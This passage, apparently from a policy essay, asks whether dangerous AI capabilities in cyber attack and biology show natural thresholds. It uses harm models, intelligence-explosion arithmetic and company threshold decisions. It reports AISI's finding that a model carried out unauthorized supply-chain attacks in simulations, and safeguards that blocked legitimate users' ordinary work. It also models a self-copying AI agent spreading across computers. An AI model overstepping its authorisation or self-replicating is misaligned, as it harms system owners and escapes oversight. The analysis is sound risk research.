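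The other conditions in Anthropic's policy partly make up for this. The requirement that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration comes closest to a natural break, because it points toward research growth that sustains itself. But such growth need not begin when the pace of progress doubles. Cotra argues that AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice its old pace. A company could stay at that pace for years or pass through it on the way to a much faster one, and its benchmark scores might look the same in both cases for the first few months.

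The practical case for a threshold of two is better. A much smaller change in pace would be hard to detect. With the same relative precision as METR's estimate, a measured pace of 1.2 times the previous one would have an interval from about 0.9 to 1.8, which includes no change. Waiting for a much larger change would leave less time to prepare. Anthropic's policy also includes the possibility of earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards.

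## Whether harm rises in a step when capability rises smoothly

Capability thresholds exist to prevent harm, and harm could rise abruptly even if models improve gradually. The start of that rise would be a good place for a threshold, even if models were spread evenly across capability levels. To look for such a rise, researchers need to estimate how much harm to expect at each level.

### Expected harm from cyber attacks

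Anterola and colleagues attempt this for cyber attack. As described earlier, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They do this separately for each kind of attack, or route, and add up the difference that AI makes in a year:

ΔE[H] = Σ_j (N_j × P_j × h_j with AI − N_j × P_j × h_j without AI)

where N_j, P_j and h_j are those three quantities for route j.

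The table gives their estimates for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it through a public interface.

| Route | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
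| Ransomware, small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four elite routes together | | | | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues say that most of these inputs are their own assumptions. The total comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided that total among ten routes by judgment, and also chose the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates.

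The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs of the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Using it as the success rate against real companies is a further assumption. The paper also calculates a rate by multiplying estimated chances for each stage of such an attack, which gives 8.4%, and it leaves the sevenfold difference unresolved.

The table also includes only harm from extra attempts, so it leaves out any help to attackers who would have tried anyway. If the model also raised those attackers' phishing success rate from the assumed 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

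### Why these figures show no step

Anterola and colleagues repeat the calculation for weaker models. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, which gives an added harm of $55.9 billion, and earlier models never completed it, which gives $49.9 billion. With the $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, these figures lie on a straight line:

added harm in billions of dollars = 49.9 + 30P

where P is the chance of completing an attack on a large firm. The slope is 30 because 7,500 extra attempts at $4 million each come to $30 billion.

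The line is straight because the calculation varies only P, so it is not evidence that real harm rises smoothly. The number of attempts, the damage and the success of simpler attacks all stay at the levels chosen for Mythos Preview, even for a model that never completes the long attack. The paper acknowledges that the number of attempts might depend on capability once models can run attacks without a human operator. If removing the operator increased the extra attempts on large firms tenfold, to 75,000, the harm from those two routes would rise from $18 billion to $180 billion. Harm could therefore rise steeply when models stop needing an operator, and this calculation would not show it.

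The authors do propose a threshold based on a break in test results. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack even once. No model did so before 2026, and they regard the change from zero as a real transition. By their figures, though, going from no completions to 2 in 10 increases the harm by only 12%. Even a model with no completions adds far more than $1 billion a year in harm, the reference figure they borrow from California's law. They reply that their threshold does not depend on the dollar estimates, but this does not explain why crossing it matters for harm.

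Ten runs are too few to show that a model's success rate is zero. The rate also rises with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off, so the authors would fix the budget and the number of runs in advance.

The paper estimates that the terms of release affect harm far more than the success rate on long attacks does. A model like Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion of harm a year if anyone could download its weights, but only about $0.3 billion if the developer restricted it to vetted customers. These figures rest on guesses about how well vetting and monitoring work. Still, harm depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do, so a change in access could cause a step in harm.

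### The missing evidence on biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but decline to give a number. Researchers can check their estimates for cyber attacks against breach reports and records of known software flaws. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, and nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds or how many casualties it causes. Experts can still estimate all three, but they can't check these estimates against past attacks.

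Tests of models do not fill the gap. Models score near the maximum on questions about planning, while the later, more practical stages have few accepted tests. Uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process, but they are small and follow no common standard. The paper calls for a test that covers every stage, that several groups have validated and on which current models still fall short of the maximum score. Without such a test, the paper can describe what a biological threshold should look like but not where it lies.

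### Removing the last obstacle

With so little data, the case for a step in harm rests mainly on how attacks work. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so one hard stage can keep an attack's overall chance close to zero. A group with a 90% chance at five stages of a six-stage attack, but only a 1% chance at the sixth, would succeed 0.6% of the time. If a model raised the sixth chance to 90%, the group would succeed 53% of the time.

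The same help makes much less difference to a group with several weaknesses. If its chance of success at each of the other five stages is 30%, raising its chance at the sixth from 1% to 90% lifts its overall chance from 0.002% to 0.2%. Improvements in a model may therefore add little to a group's chance of success until only one obstacle remains, and then add a lot. The "bottlenecks" in the companies' definitions are based on this reasoning, which doesn't depend on the steep rise that comes from improving at every stage at once.

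The overall chance of success can rise steeply without rising in a step. If five of the six stages each have a 90% chance of success, the overall chance rises in proportion to the chance at the sixth. When the sixth stage has a 45% chance, the overall chance is 27%, half of what it would be at 90%. Harm therefore rises in a step only if the model's help with the sixth stage does.

There may also be no single last obstacle. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers can often choose between several ways of completing a stage, which makes success at that stage more likely than with any one method alone. If an attacker can try three independent methods, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Improving any one method then raises the overall chance only modestly.

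The last obstacle may also be one that a language model cannot remove. If one stage needs practical skill or equipment and its success rate stays at 1%, the whole attack can't succeed more than 1% of the time, however good the model's advice becomes. Anterola and colleagues think that specialized biological software and laboratory automation are already making such barriers easier to overcome. Harm could then rise steeply because laboratory equipment improved, even if the language model did not change.

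### Attackers who need different amounts of help

Even if each attacker faces a sharp threshold, the total harm may not, because attackers differ in what they lack. Call the amount of AI help that an attacker needs in order to succeed their shortfall, and suppose that anyone with less help than this always fails and anyone with more always succeeds. If shortfalls follow a normal curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the share of attackers who succeed with help a is

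share = Φ(a − 5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Raising the help from 4 to 6 lifts the share from 16% to 84%. Thousands of individual steps add up to a smooth curve.

If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same rise would happen between 4.9 and 5.1, and most rule-makers could treat it as a step. So how sharp the rise is depends on how similar the attackers' needs are. Amateurs, trained specialists and state programs need very different amounts of help, which should make the rise more gradual. Shared defences could make it sharper. If thousands of companies rely on the same software, they all become vulnerable at about the same time once a model can break it.

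The curve also changes if a single success would be a catastrophe, because the chance that anyone succeeds then matters more than expected harm. If 1,000 would-be attackers have independent shortfalls that follow the first curve, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 10% to 90% as the help increases from about 1.3 to 2.2. For a typical attacker, the same rise occurs between 3.7 and 6.3. The danger therefore arrives earlier and over a narrower range, at a point that depends on the few most capable attackers. A normal curve fitted to ordinary attackers would be least informative about those few.

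Defenders' responses also change the curve. If defenders respond to each extra point of help to attackers by making attacks half a point harder, the share of attackers who succeed rises from 16% to 84% between 8 and 12 points of help, instead of between 4 and 6, so the rise is half as steep. If defenders need a year to respond, harm may follow the original curve for that year and then fall.

Anterola and colleagues leave defensive responses out of their main estimate, though the same models can help companies find flaws and detect intrusions. As a check, they calculate the total if defensive AI prevented some of the added harm from the four simplest routes. Preventing half of that harm would cut the total from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and preventing three-quarters would cut it to $30.7 billion.

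### When each copy makes more than one copy

A better candidate for a natural threshold is a *critical point*, a value at which a process that would have died out starts to sustain itself. The simplest example is an AI agent that copies itself onto other people's computers. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. Starting from one copy, the expected total is

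1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1.

At R = 0.95 the total is 20 copies, and at R = 0.99 it is 100. At R = 1.05 the total has no limit, and the expected number of copies doubles about every 14 generations. A small, smooth increase in R therefore changes the outcome from a contained incident to open-ended growth.

This is a real break, and unlike the bottleneck argument it does not need attackers to be alike. However, R depends on how quickly defenders respond as well as on the model's capability. Suppose each copy attacks 100 computers before defenders remove it. R reaches 1 when 1% of the attacks succeed. If defenders learn to remove copies twice as fast, each copy attacks only 50 computers, and the critical success rate doubles to 2%. The same model could therefore be above the critical point one month and below it the next. Testing only the model's skill at copying itself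 would not reveal which side it was on.

The break is also less sharp than the formula suggests, because a small outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. For an outbreak that starts from one copy, the chance of lasting growth rises gradually from zero as R passes 1. It is 9% at R = 1.05 and 58% at R = 1.5 if the number of new copies per copy follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. An attacker who released 100 copies at once would remove most of this uncertainty.

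The number of vulnerable computers also limits growth. In the simplest epidemic model, where no computer is infected twice, a lasting outbreak eventually reaches about 9% of the vulnerable machines at R = 1.05 and 58% at R = 1.5. If a million machines are vulnerable, the outbreak at R = 1.05 reaches about 94,000, which is still vastly more than 20 copies. But the eventual damage increases continuously above the critical point, and the fewer machines are vulnerable, the harder it is to distinguish lasting outbreaks from ones that die out.

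### When AI research speeds itself up

AI research may have a critical point of the same kind. Better AI speeds up research, but improvements also get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson ask which effect would be stronger once AI could do all the research on a fixed stock of computer hardware.

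They illustrate the two possibilities with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds eight months, so the formula predicts infinite progress by then. The dividing line between the two cases is when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which exactly cancels the doubling of the workforce.

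Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. Above 1 progress accelerates, and below 1 it slows down.

Researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and an estimate of 0.8 for computer chess. They adjust upward for gains these figures leave out, such as new abilities, and reach a best guess of 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the evidence inconclusive.

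### Where the critical point would lie

The feedback loop depends on how much AI contributes to research as well as on r, so even an exact value of r would not give a capability threshold. Suppose a 1% gain in AI's output raises total research output by f%, with people supplying the rest. Acceleration sustains itself when f × r is greater than 1. If r is 4, f needs to exceed only 0.25, which might describe a company that still relies mostly on its staff. If r is 1.4, f must exceed about 0.71. If r is below 1, acceleration never sustains itself, even with full automation. Eth and Davidson's estimates therefore allow the critical point to come well before full automation, close to it, or not at all.

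There is also no guarantee that f will stay the same. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or models to design them. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), show that the result depends on how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. If they are poor substitutes, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, because the fixed stock of hardware limits what they can test. The loop can then become explosive only if ideas are so easy to find that human research alone would also have led to an explosion. If they are good substitutes, an explosion is at least possible. Published estimates differ on which case applies.

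*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which research labor is a fairly poor substitute for compute. In that example, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit would rule out endless acceleration, but a 30-fold speed-up would still be dangerous, even without a critical point.

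Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing power, and that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Eth and Davidson concede that this helps less if experiments have to grow along with the best models to remain useful.

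Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. The compute needed to run AI must fall fast enough to keep adding AI researchers on the same hardware, and AI must take over new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work does not become a bottleneck. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

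For new tasks, Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45. For efficiency it is only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and superhuman judgment about what to research, which could make one more likely.

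As with a self-copying agent, the surroundings matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models how advances in other fields and the money from growth also feed back into research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. A company's models could therefore cross the critical point because of automation elsewhere.

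In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions on all sides weaker than most people realize. Two METR researchers take a similar position in a note, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they find overwhelming evidence for none of them and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the most uncertain link to be how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. Turning the critical point into a capability threshold would require knowing the size of this effect.

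### How much changes at the critical point

Crossing the critical point might make little difference at first. The table applies Eth and Davidson's formula to a company that has just automated all its research and whose first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 135% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 104% | 10 |
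| 1.00 | 100% | 12 |
| 1.05 | 97% | 15 |
| 1.10 | 94% | 21 |
| 1.20 | 89% | No limit after about nine months |

Progress within the year changes smoothly as r passes 1. The formula gives unlimited progress in that time only when r is above about 1.14, a figure that depends on the length of the first doubling. Even then, real progress would be limited. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches what the hardware can physically support, though they think that limit may be far above the first fully automated systems. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the distance to that limit one of the main inputs to their model.

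Governments might also keep AI progress close to the critical point, without a clear crossing, by slowing research when it seemed too fast and easing restrictions when it seemed too slow. Eth and Davidson compare r to the reproduction number of COVID, which stayed near 1 in many countries for long periods because people imposed restrictions when infections rose and dropped them when infections fell.

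A company can also be in danger well below the critical point. At r = 0.95, progress eventually slows, but the first year still brings ten doublings. Eth and Davidson roughly estimated AI progress in early 2025 at six doublings a year, even counting the gains from better and more plentiful hardware.

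## How companies decided that models had reached biological and cyber thresholds

If a dangerous capability had a natural break at its threshold, most models would fall clearly above or below it. Companies could then classify a new model quickly, outsiders would tend to agree, and few models would stay in doubt. Two cases allow a rough check of whether this happens. Since 2025 Anthropic has had to decide whether its models give serious help with known biological weapons, and in 2026 OpenAI twice placed a model at a new level for cyber attack.

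### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. According to the company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), test results meant that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would seriously help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous. It did rule out such help from Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation.

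In one trial used as evidence, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people with only the internet scored 25%, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet score. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the internet score, or 70%. Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but with a margin of error of 13 points, its true score could have been above it. Sonnet 4 was well below the threshold even with its margin of 11 points. All the participants with Opus 4 still made critical errors.

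A threshold set as a ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. If the internet group had scored above 36%, even perfect plans from people using the model would have scored less than 2.8 times as high.

Quicker tests did not settle whether models had reached the biological threshold. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 22%. Opus 4.6 scored 48%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic kept under its ordinary safeguards, had already scored 40%. On a longer virology task with a cutoff of 0.80, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and kept the ordinary safeguards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and got the stricter ones. These scores show no wide gap around the cutoff.

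Anthropic then made Opus 4 the practical cut-off. It applies the stricter safeguards to any model with at least Opus 4's general capability, and reserves the expensive planning trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. The February 2026 report therefore gives Opus 4's trial result in its assessment of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic never put through such a trial. The rule is cautious and easy to apply, but it does not establish whether any of these models has reached the threshold.

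Anthropic conceded as much that month, when it called biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, because the tests are only stand-ins for a project that would take an attacker months. Anthropic also lacks good information about who the attackers would be and how skilled they are. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

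Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards also did not take full effect at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapon filters did not cover some of its traffic until April 2026, eleven months after it introduced them.

### Trials in a laboratory

A written plan does not test practical laboratory skill. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal any. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger study.

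*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be that study, a trial run by the research group Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025, and nobody taught them the techniques. Together, their five tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

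The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Results on smaller steps were more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the later tasks. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the chance of success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that interval is just below Anthropic's line of 2.8, but Anthropic's ratio measures the quality of a plan rather than success at a laboratory task.

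So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed without models, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. They would have needed about 630 participants for an 80% chance, by a standard approximation.

The trial still shows a gap between how models perform on tests and how much they help in practice. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers. Yet the models often gave novices wrong genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task, and the novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single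 model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate the worst case, since a more practised user might get much more help from the same models.

### Why slow trials fall behind

Active Site published its results on 18 February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. By publication, Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.6. The leading models' scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by about 15 points a year, or about 11 points in nine months. A trial four times the size, or one that gave novices longer to finish, would probably have fallen even further behind the newest models.

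Slow trials can confirm that a model has passed a threshold, though perhaps long after its release. Such a finding remains useful because a stronger successor has presumably passed the threshold too. But slow trials can hardly ever show that the newest model is below the threshold, because finding that an old model gives no serious help does not show that a stronger successor gives none.

A similar difficulty affects Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that this decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

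Experts also disagree about what the tests mean. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overstate the need for hands-on know-how as a barrier, which may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

Better evidence may narrow the disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen Active Site's results and one another's forecasts. The respondents also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory success, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is a large increase in danger, but smaller than someone would expect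 if laboratory skill were the last obstacle.

OpenAI's biology classification has been provisional for longer than Anthropic's had been by February. OpenAI later recalled that its models were approaching the High level in June 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still rated Astra High only as a precaution and said that laboratory trials might change that conclusion. Astra passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. On one of them, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, short of the 80% mark, but counting its refusals as correct raised its score to 90%.

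### OpenAI's High level for cyber attack

OpenAI's models approached the High level for cyber attack gradually. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and expected models to reach High soon. It used the same words about GPT-5.2-Codex.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in this area. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the level but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026), however, quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it "our first model that hits 'high'". The safeguards were the same either way, but Altman's statement implies that OpenAI had established that the model reached the level, which the company had said it could not do.

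OpenAI never announced which model had definitely reached the High threshold. By August it described GPT-5.6 Sol as High without the earlier caveat, and by September it had retired its two tests for that level because models had saturated them. The doubt seems to have ended because later models were clearly above the threshold, without anyone determining whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it.

### From "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra

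OpenAI made its decision about the Critical level much faster. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it.

OpenAI based the later finding on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, but the software flaws it uses were old enough that the model might have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling another one. OpenAI therefore tested the models on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

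OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack well-protected versions of a widely used web browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded against both. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They then asked Astra to try the official release, which took another 12 hours.

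The main change between the two announcements was in the evidence. OpenAI attributed its firmer conclusion to further evaluations, not to a stronger model. It did not specify whether both assessments used the same version of Astra, and it had been training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. But such training is unlikely to improve a model's ability to carry out attacks, and OpenAI delayed some larger training runs for future versions until 28 August.

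The weaker finding was enough for OpenAI to act. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and tightened the protection of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* adds that OpenAI told the White House of its plan to delay the release. By September the company had also strengthened the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

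OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate users' ordinary work, including tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI relied partly on Astra being better behaved than its predecessors. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That finding is about how Astra tends to behave, so it is relevant to the safeguards but not to whether Astra had reached the capability threshold.

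### Outside tests of Astra

The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The table combines Irregular's results with some of OpenAI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real products (Irregular, 226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |
| Long attack scenarios (Irregular, average success on 10) | 27% | 59% |
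| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Software like that in OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 22 targets) | 5% | 45% |
| Analysing programs without their source code (OpenAI, 262 challenges, four tries) | 69% | 99% |

The improvement was uneven. Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion, a skill that many real attacks require. It solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's top category and had no success against fully hardened targets.

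The last result casts doubt on OpenAI's finding, because both of the framework's tests for Critical refer to "hardened" systems or targets. The two sets of results can be reconciled, since OpenAI's experts chose different targets and let as many as 64 copies of Astra work together for many hours. Irregular may also have used a stricter definition of "hardened". But the framework's more relevant test requires success against "many" such systems, and OpenAI described detailed work on only two. Irregular concluded that misuse of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not judge whether the model met OpenAI's definition. The wording of the threshold was therefore hard to apply, even to a model with a large lead over its predecessor.

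### Test error and the size of steps

Whether a company can tell if a model has reached a threshold depends on the accuracy of its tests as well as on the model's capability. Suppose a company measures capability in points with a standard error of s, and wants 95% confidence before deciding either way. It can rule the threshold out only for models that score more than 1.64s below it, and can declare it reached only for models that score more than 1.64s above it. Models that score between these limits, a band about 3.3s wide, remain in doubt.

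If s is 5 points and the best models improve smoothly by 15 points a year, the band is 16 points wide and the best model will be in it for about 13 months. If s is 1 point, the best model will be in the band for less than three months. The "cannot rule out" standard applies from the bottom of the band upward, so a company that uses it will apply safeguards earlier if its tests are less precise.

The size of the steps between releases also matters. If each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, a band 16 points wide will always contain at least one model, but a band 3.3 points wide will contain one only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the company will go from a model clearly below the line to one clearly above it. The line will then look like a natural break, even though capability is continuous and the company could have found intermediate cases by testing copies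 of the newer model saved during training.

The biology results are consistent with dangerous capability rising continuously and being measured with poor tests. It was unclear whether several successive models had reached the threshold, and scores on the quick tests passed those of experts without any obvious change in danger. This is evidence against a gap in capability wide enough for the tests to detect, but they could have missed a narrower one. The slow approach to OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attack looks similar. Two models fell just short of the threshold, and OpenAI could not tell whether a third had reached it.

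Astra fits the other pattern, in which a large increase in capability made a threshold easier to apply. In Irregular's tests of attacks on real products, its odds of success were about 3.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models are only four points apart on Epoch AI's general index, or about three months of progress. The increase was therefore much larger in cyber attack than in general ability, perhaps because OpenAI specifically improved the relevant skills.

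A step between two of OpenAI's models does not show a gap among all models, since other companies' models may lie between them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results for four earlier models on its expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The two companies' models alternate in the ranking. The 16-point gap in the middle is unremarkable, because a gap that large would occur about 25% of the time if the two middle scores fell at random between the highest and the lowest.

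Companies may have reached decisions faster for cyber than for biology mainly because cyber capabilities are easier to check. When a model breaks into a computer in a test laboratory, experts can confirm it the same day. Nobody can run the corresponding experiment with a biological weapon, and the harmless substitute took eight weeks of laboratory work and another six months to publish. Cyber decisions would therefore be faster even if both capabilities rose equally smoothly.

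## Whether a hard cut-off can be justified on a continuous scale

Doctors had this dispute over high blood pressure in the 1950s, when two leading British physicians disagreed about whether people with the condition formed a separate group. Robert Platt, a professor in Manchester, thought they did. According to Pearce's *The Pickering-Platt debate*, Platt believed that pressure climbs steeply in middle age in one population and hardly rises in the other, and suggested that a single dominant gene might explain the difference. George Pickering, who became Regius Professor of Medicine at Oxford, held that pressure varies continuously with a single peak, and that "hypertension" is only a name for the upper end of the range. He wrote that doctors could make it "as common or as rare as we wish" depending on where they drew the line.

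Platt and Pickering both looked for the answer in the shape of the distribution, with little success. Platt's last paper on the subject covered only 350 siblings of 178 patients, and Pickering pointed out that chance could produce any number of peaks in so small a sample. Pickering had far more readings, but he had adjusted them for age and sex, and Platt found a different number of peaks when he recalculated the original figures. Doctors also tended to round readings to favorite digits, which made the distribution harder to interpret.

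Other evidence supported Pickering. Large studies in the 1960s found that the risk of heart disease and stroke rises progressively with blood pressure, and early trials showed that lowering it helps. In 1975 Tudor Hart, a Welsh general practitioner, wrote in *The management of high blood pressure in general practice* that blood pressure and the associated mortality vary "without any natural breaks", apart from a tiny minority of cases with a known cause. Later genetic evidence also supported Pickering. Naderi, Warren and Munroe (2025), in *Harnessing the power of genomics in hypertension*, describe a study of about a million people that found 2,103 independent genetic signals for blood pressure. A common variant typically shifts blood pressure by about half a unit, on a scale where 120 is an ordinary reading.

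Platt gave up the single-gene explanation but still thought the smooth curve might contain two or more overlapping populations with different risks at the same blood pressure. That remains possible, since the combined curve of two groups can have a single peak. Pickering conceded that a single gene might explain a small number of cases.

### How doctors draw the line

Pickering then set treatment thresholds himself. He chose the diastolic pressures (the lower number in a reading) at which untreated patients had died at more than twice the expected rate over 20 years, with different thresholds for men and women and for two age groups. People below the thresholds were also at risk. Insurance records showed that men with a diastolic pressure of 90 at age 45 lost three years of life. But Tudor Hart accepted the thresholds because nobody had convincing evidence that treatment reduced deaths at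 lower pressures, and the drugs could cause diabetes. He expected doctors to revise the thresholds as the evidence changed.

Doctors have repeatedly revised the blood pressure threshold for treatment, as *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* (Flacco, Minoia and colleagues, 2026) shows in a review of 32 guidelines. The first official American guideline, in 1977, called for drugs at a diastolic pressure of 105. The threshold fell to 95 in the 1980s and became a combined threshold of 140/90 in 1993. Since 2017, American doctors have treated some patients from 130/80.

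The current American rule for treatment also depends on a patient's other risks. According to *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline*, people at 130/80 or above should start drugs at once if they have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease, or at least a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Others at that pressure should first try changing their diet and habits for three to six months (American College of Cardiology [ACC], 2025). The World Health Organization still defines hypertension as 140/90 or above, so a person at 135/85 has it under the American definition but not the WHO's.

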